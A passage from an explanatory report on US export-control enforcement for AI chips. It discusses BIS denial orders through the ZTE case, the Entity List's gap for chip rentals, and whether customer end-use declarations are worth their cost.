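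A denial order can be broader, since it normally also forbids others from supplying or servicing the items involved. BIS can issue a renewable temporary order of up to 180 days, without hearing the company first, to prevent an imminent violation.

The best example of a denial order taking effect after a false statement is the case of ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment manufacturer. In 2017 ZTE admitted illegal exports to Iran and agreed to a settlement that included a suspended seven-year denial order. It also told BIS that it had disciplined, or was disciplining, 39 employees and officials. BIS concluded that these statements were false and activated the order in April 2018, nine months after ZTE had repeated them. Within a month ZTE, which relied on American components, said its main operations had stopped.

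The ZTE case shows that losing access can be a severe penalty, but also that the threat can be hard to sustain. President Trump intervened, and BIS lifted the order in July 2018 after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replace its board. BIS also had unusual advantages, because ZTE had already signed a settlement, had a large business to lose and could not quickly reappear under another name.

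The Entity List has a gap for rentals, because renting out a chip has not generally counted as an export. Listing a data center operator such as Megaspeed threatens its supply of new hardware. Listing a tenant may have less effect, especially if the tenant rents machines already in Texas. Many providers would probably still refuse a listed customer to protect their reputation.

These measures can also be slow or hurt honest buyers. BIS listed Megaspeed about two years after the investigation began. In November, it announced a license requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Under that requirement, BIS doesn't have to prove that any particular buyer lied, but honest buyers in those countries also face delays.

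### Whether the paperwork is worth collecting

Critics can argue that the cost of declarations falls on honest companies, since dishonest ones can sign without doing the work. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers, 20 had a prohibited purpose and 19 of those were willing to lie. If each customer spent $20,000 on a careful officer certification, the total cost would be $20 million, nearly all of it borne by the 980 honest ones. If this kept away two dishonest customers, it would cost $10 million for each. Greg Thomas, whose firm monitors grey markets in chips, told Gerut that for smugglers "the money is just too good". The American charging documents also support the critics, since private messages often prove a defendant's knowledge better than a form could.

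Supporters see the declaration as a cheap precondition for later enforcement. A short form might take $200 worth of a customer's time, which reduces the total in the example to $200,000. It doesn't have to deter many people to be worth that. The form can establish what the customer claimed before anyone knew there was a problem, and investigators can't create that evidence two years later. In Singapore, prosecutors were able to bring charges over false claims about end users while they still did not know where the servers had gone.

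Customers' declarations can also be evidence against the providers that collect them. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say* reports that the law firm Gibson Dunn thought the guidance BIS published in May 2025 would "lay the groundwork for aggressive BIS enforcement". It also reports that a BIS official promised larger penalties where exporters had ignored red flags or failed to investigate properly. A provider with many implausible declarations on file would have trouble arguing that it had noticed nothing suspicious. The threat of punishment may work best on providers, since they usually have assets, a permanent address and a continuing need for chips.

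The evidence favours a short, specific form for most customers over an expensive certification for everyone. The evidence on whether even the short form deters lies is much weaker. Providers could test this as the Danish tax authority did, by telling a random half of new customers that an auditor will check their contracts and payments, then comparing how many in each half withdraw or change their answers. A single provider with 1,000 customers might have only ten dishonest ones in each half, so a useful test would need many providers.
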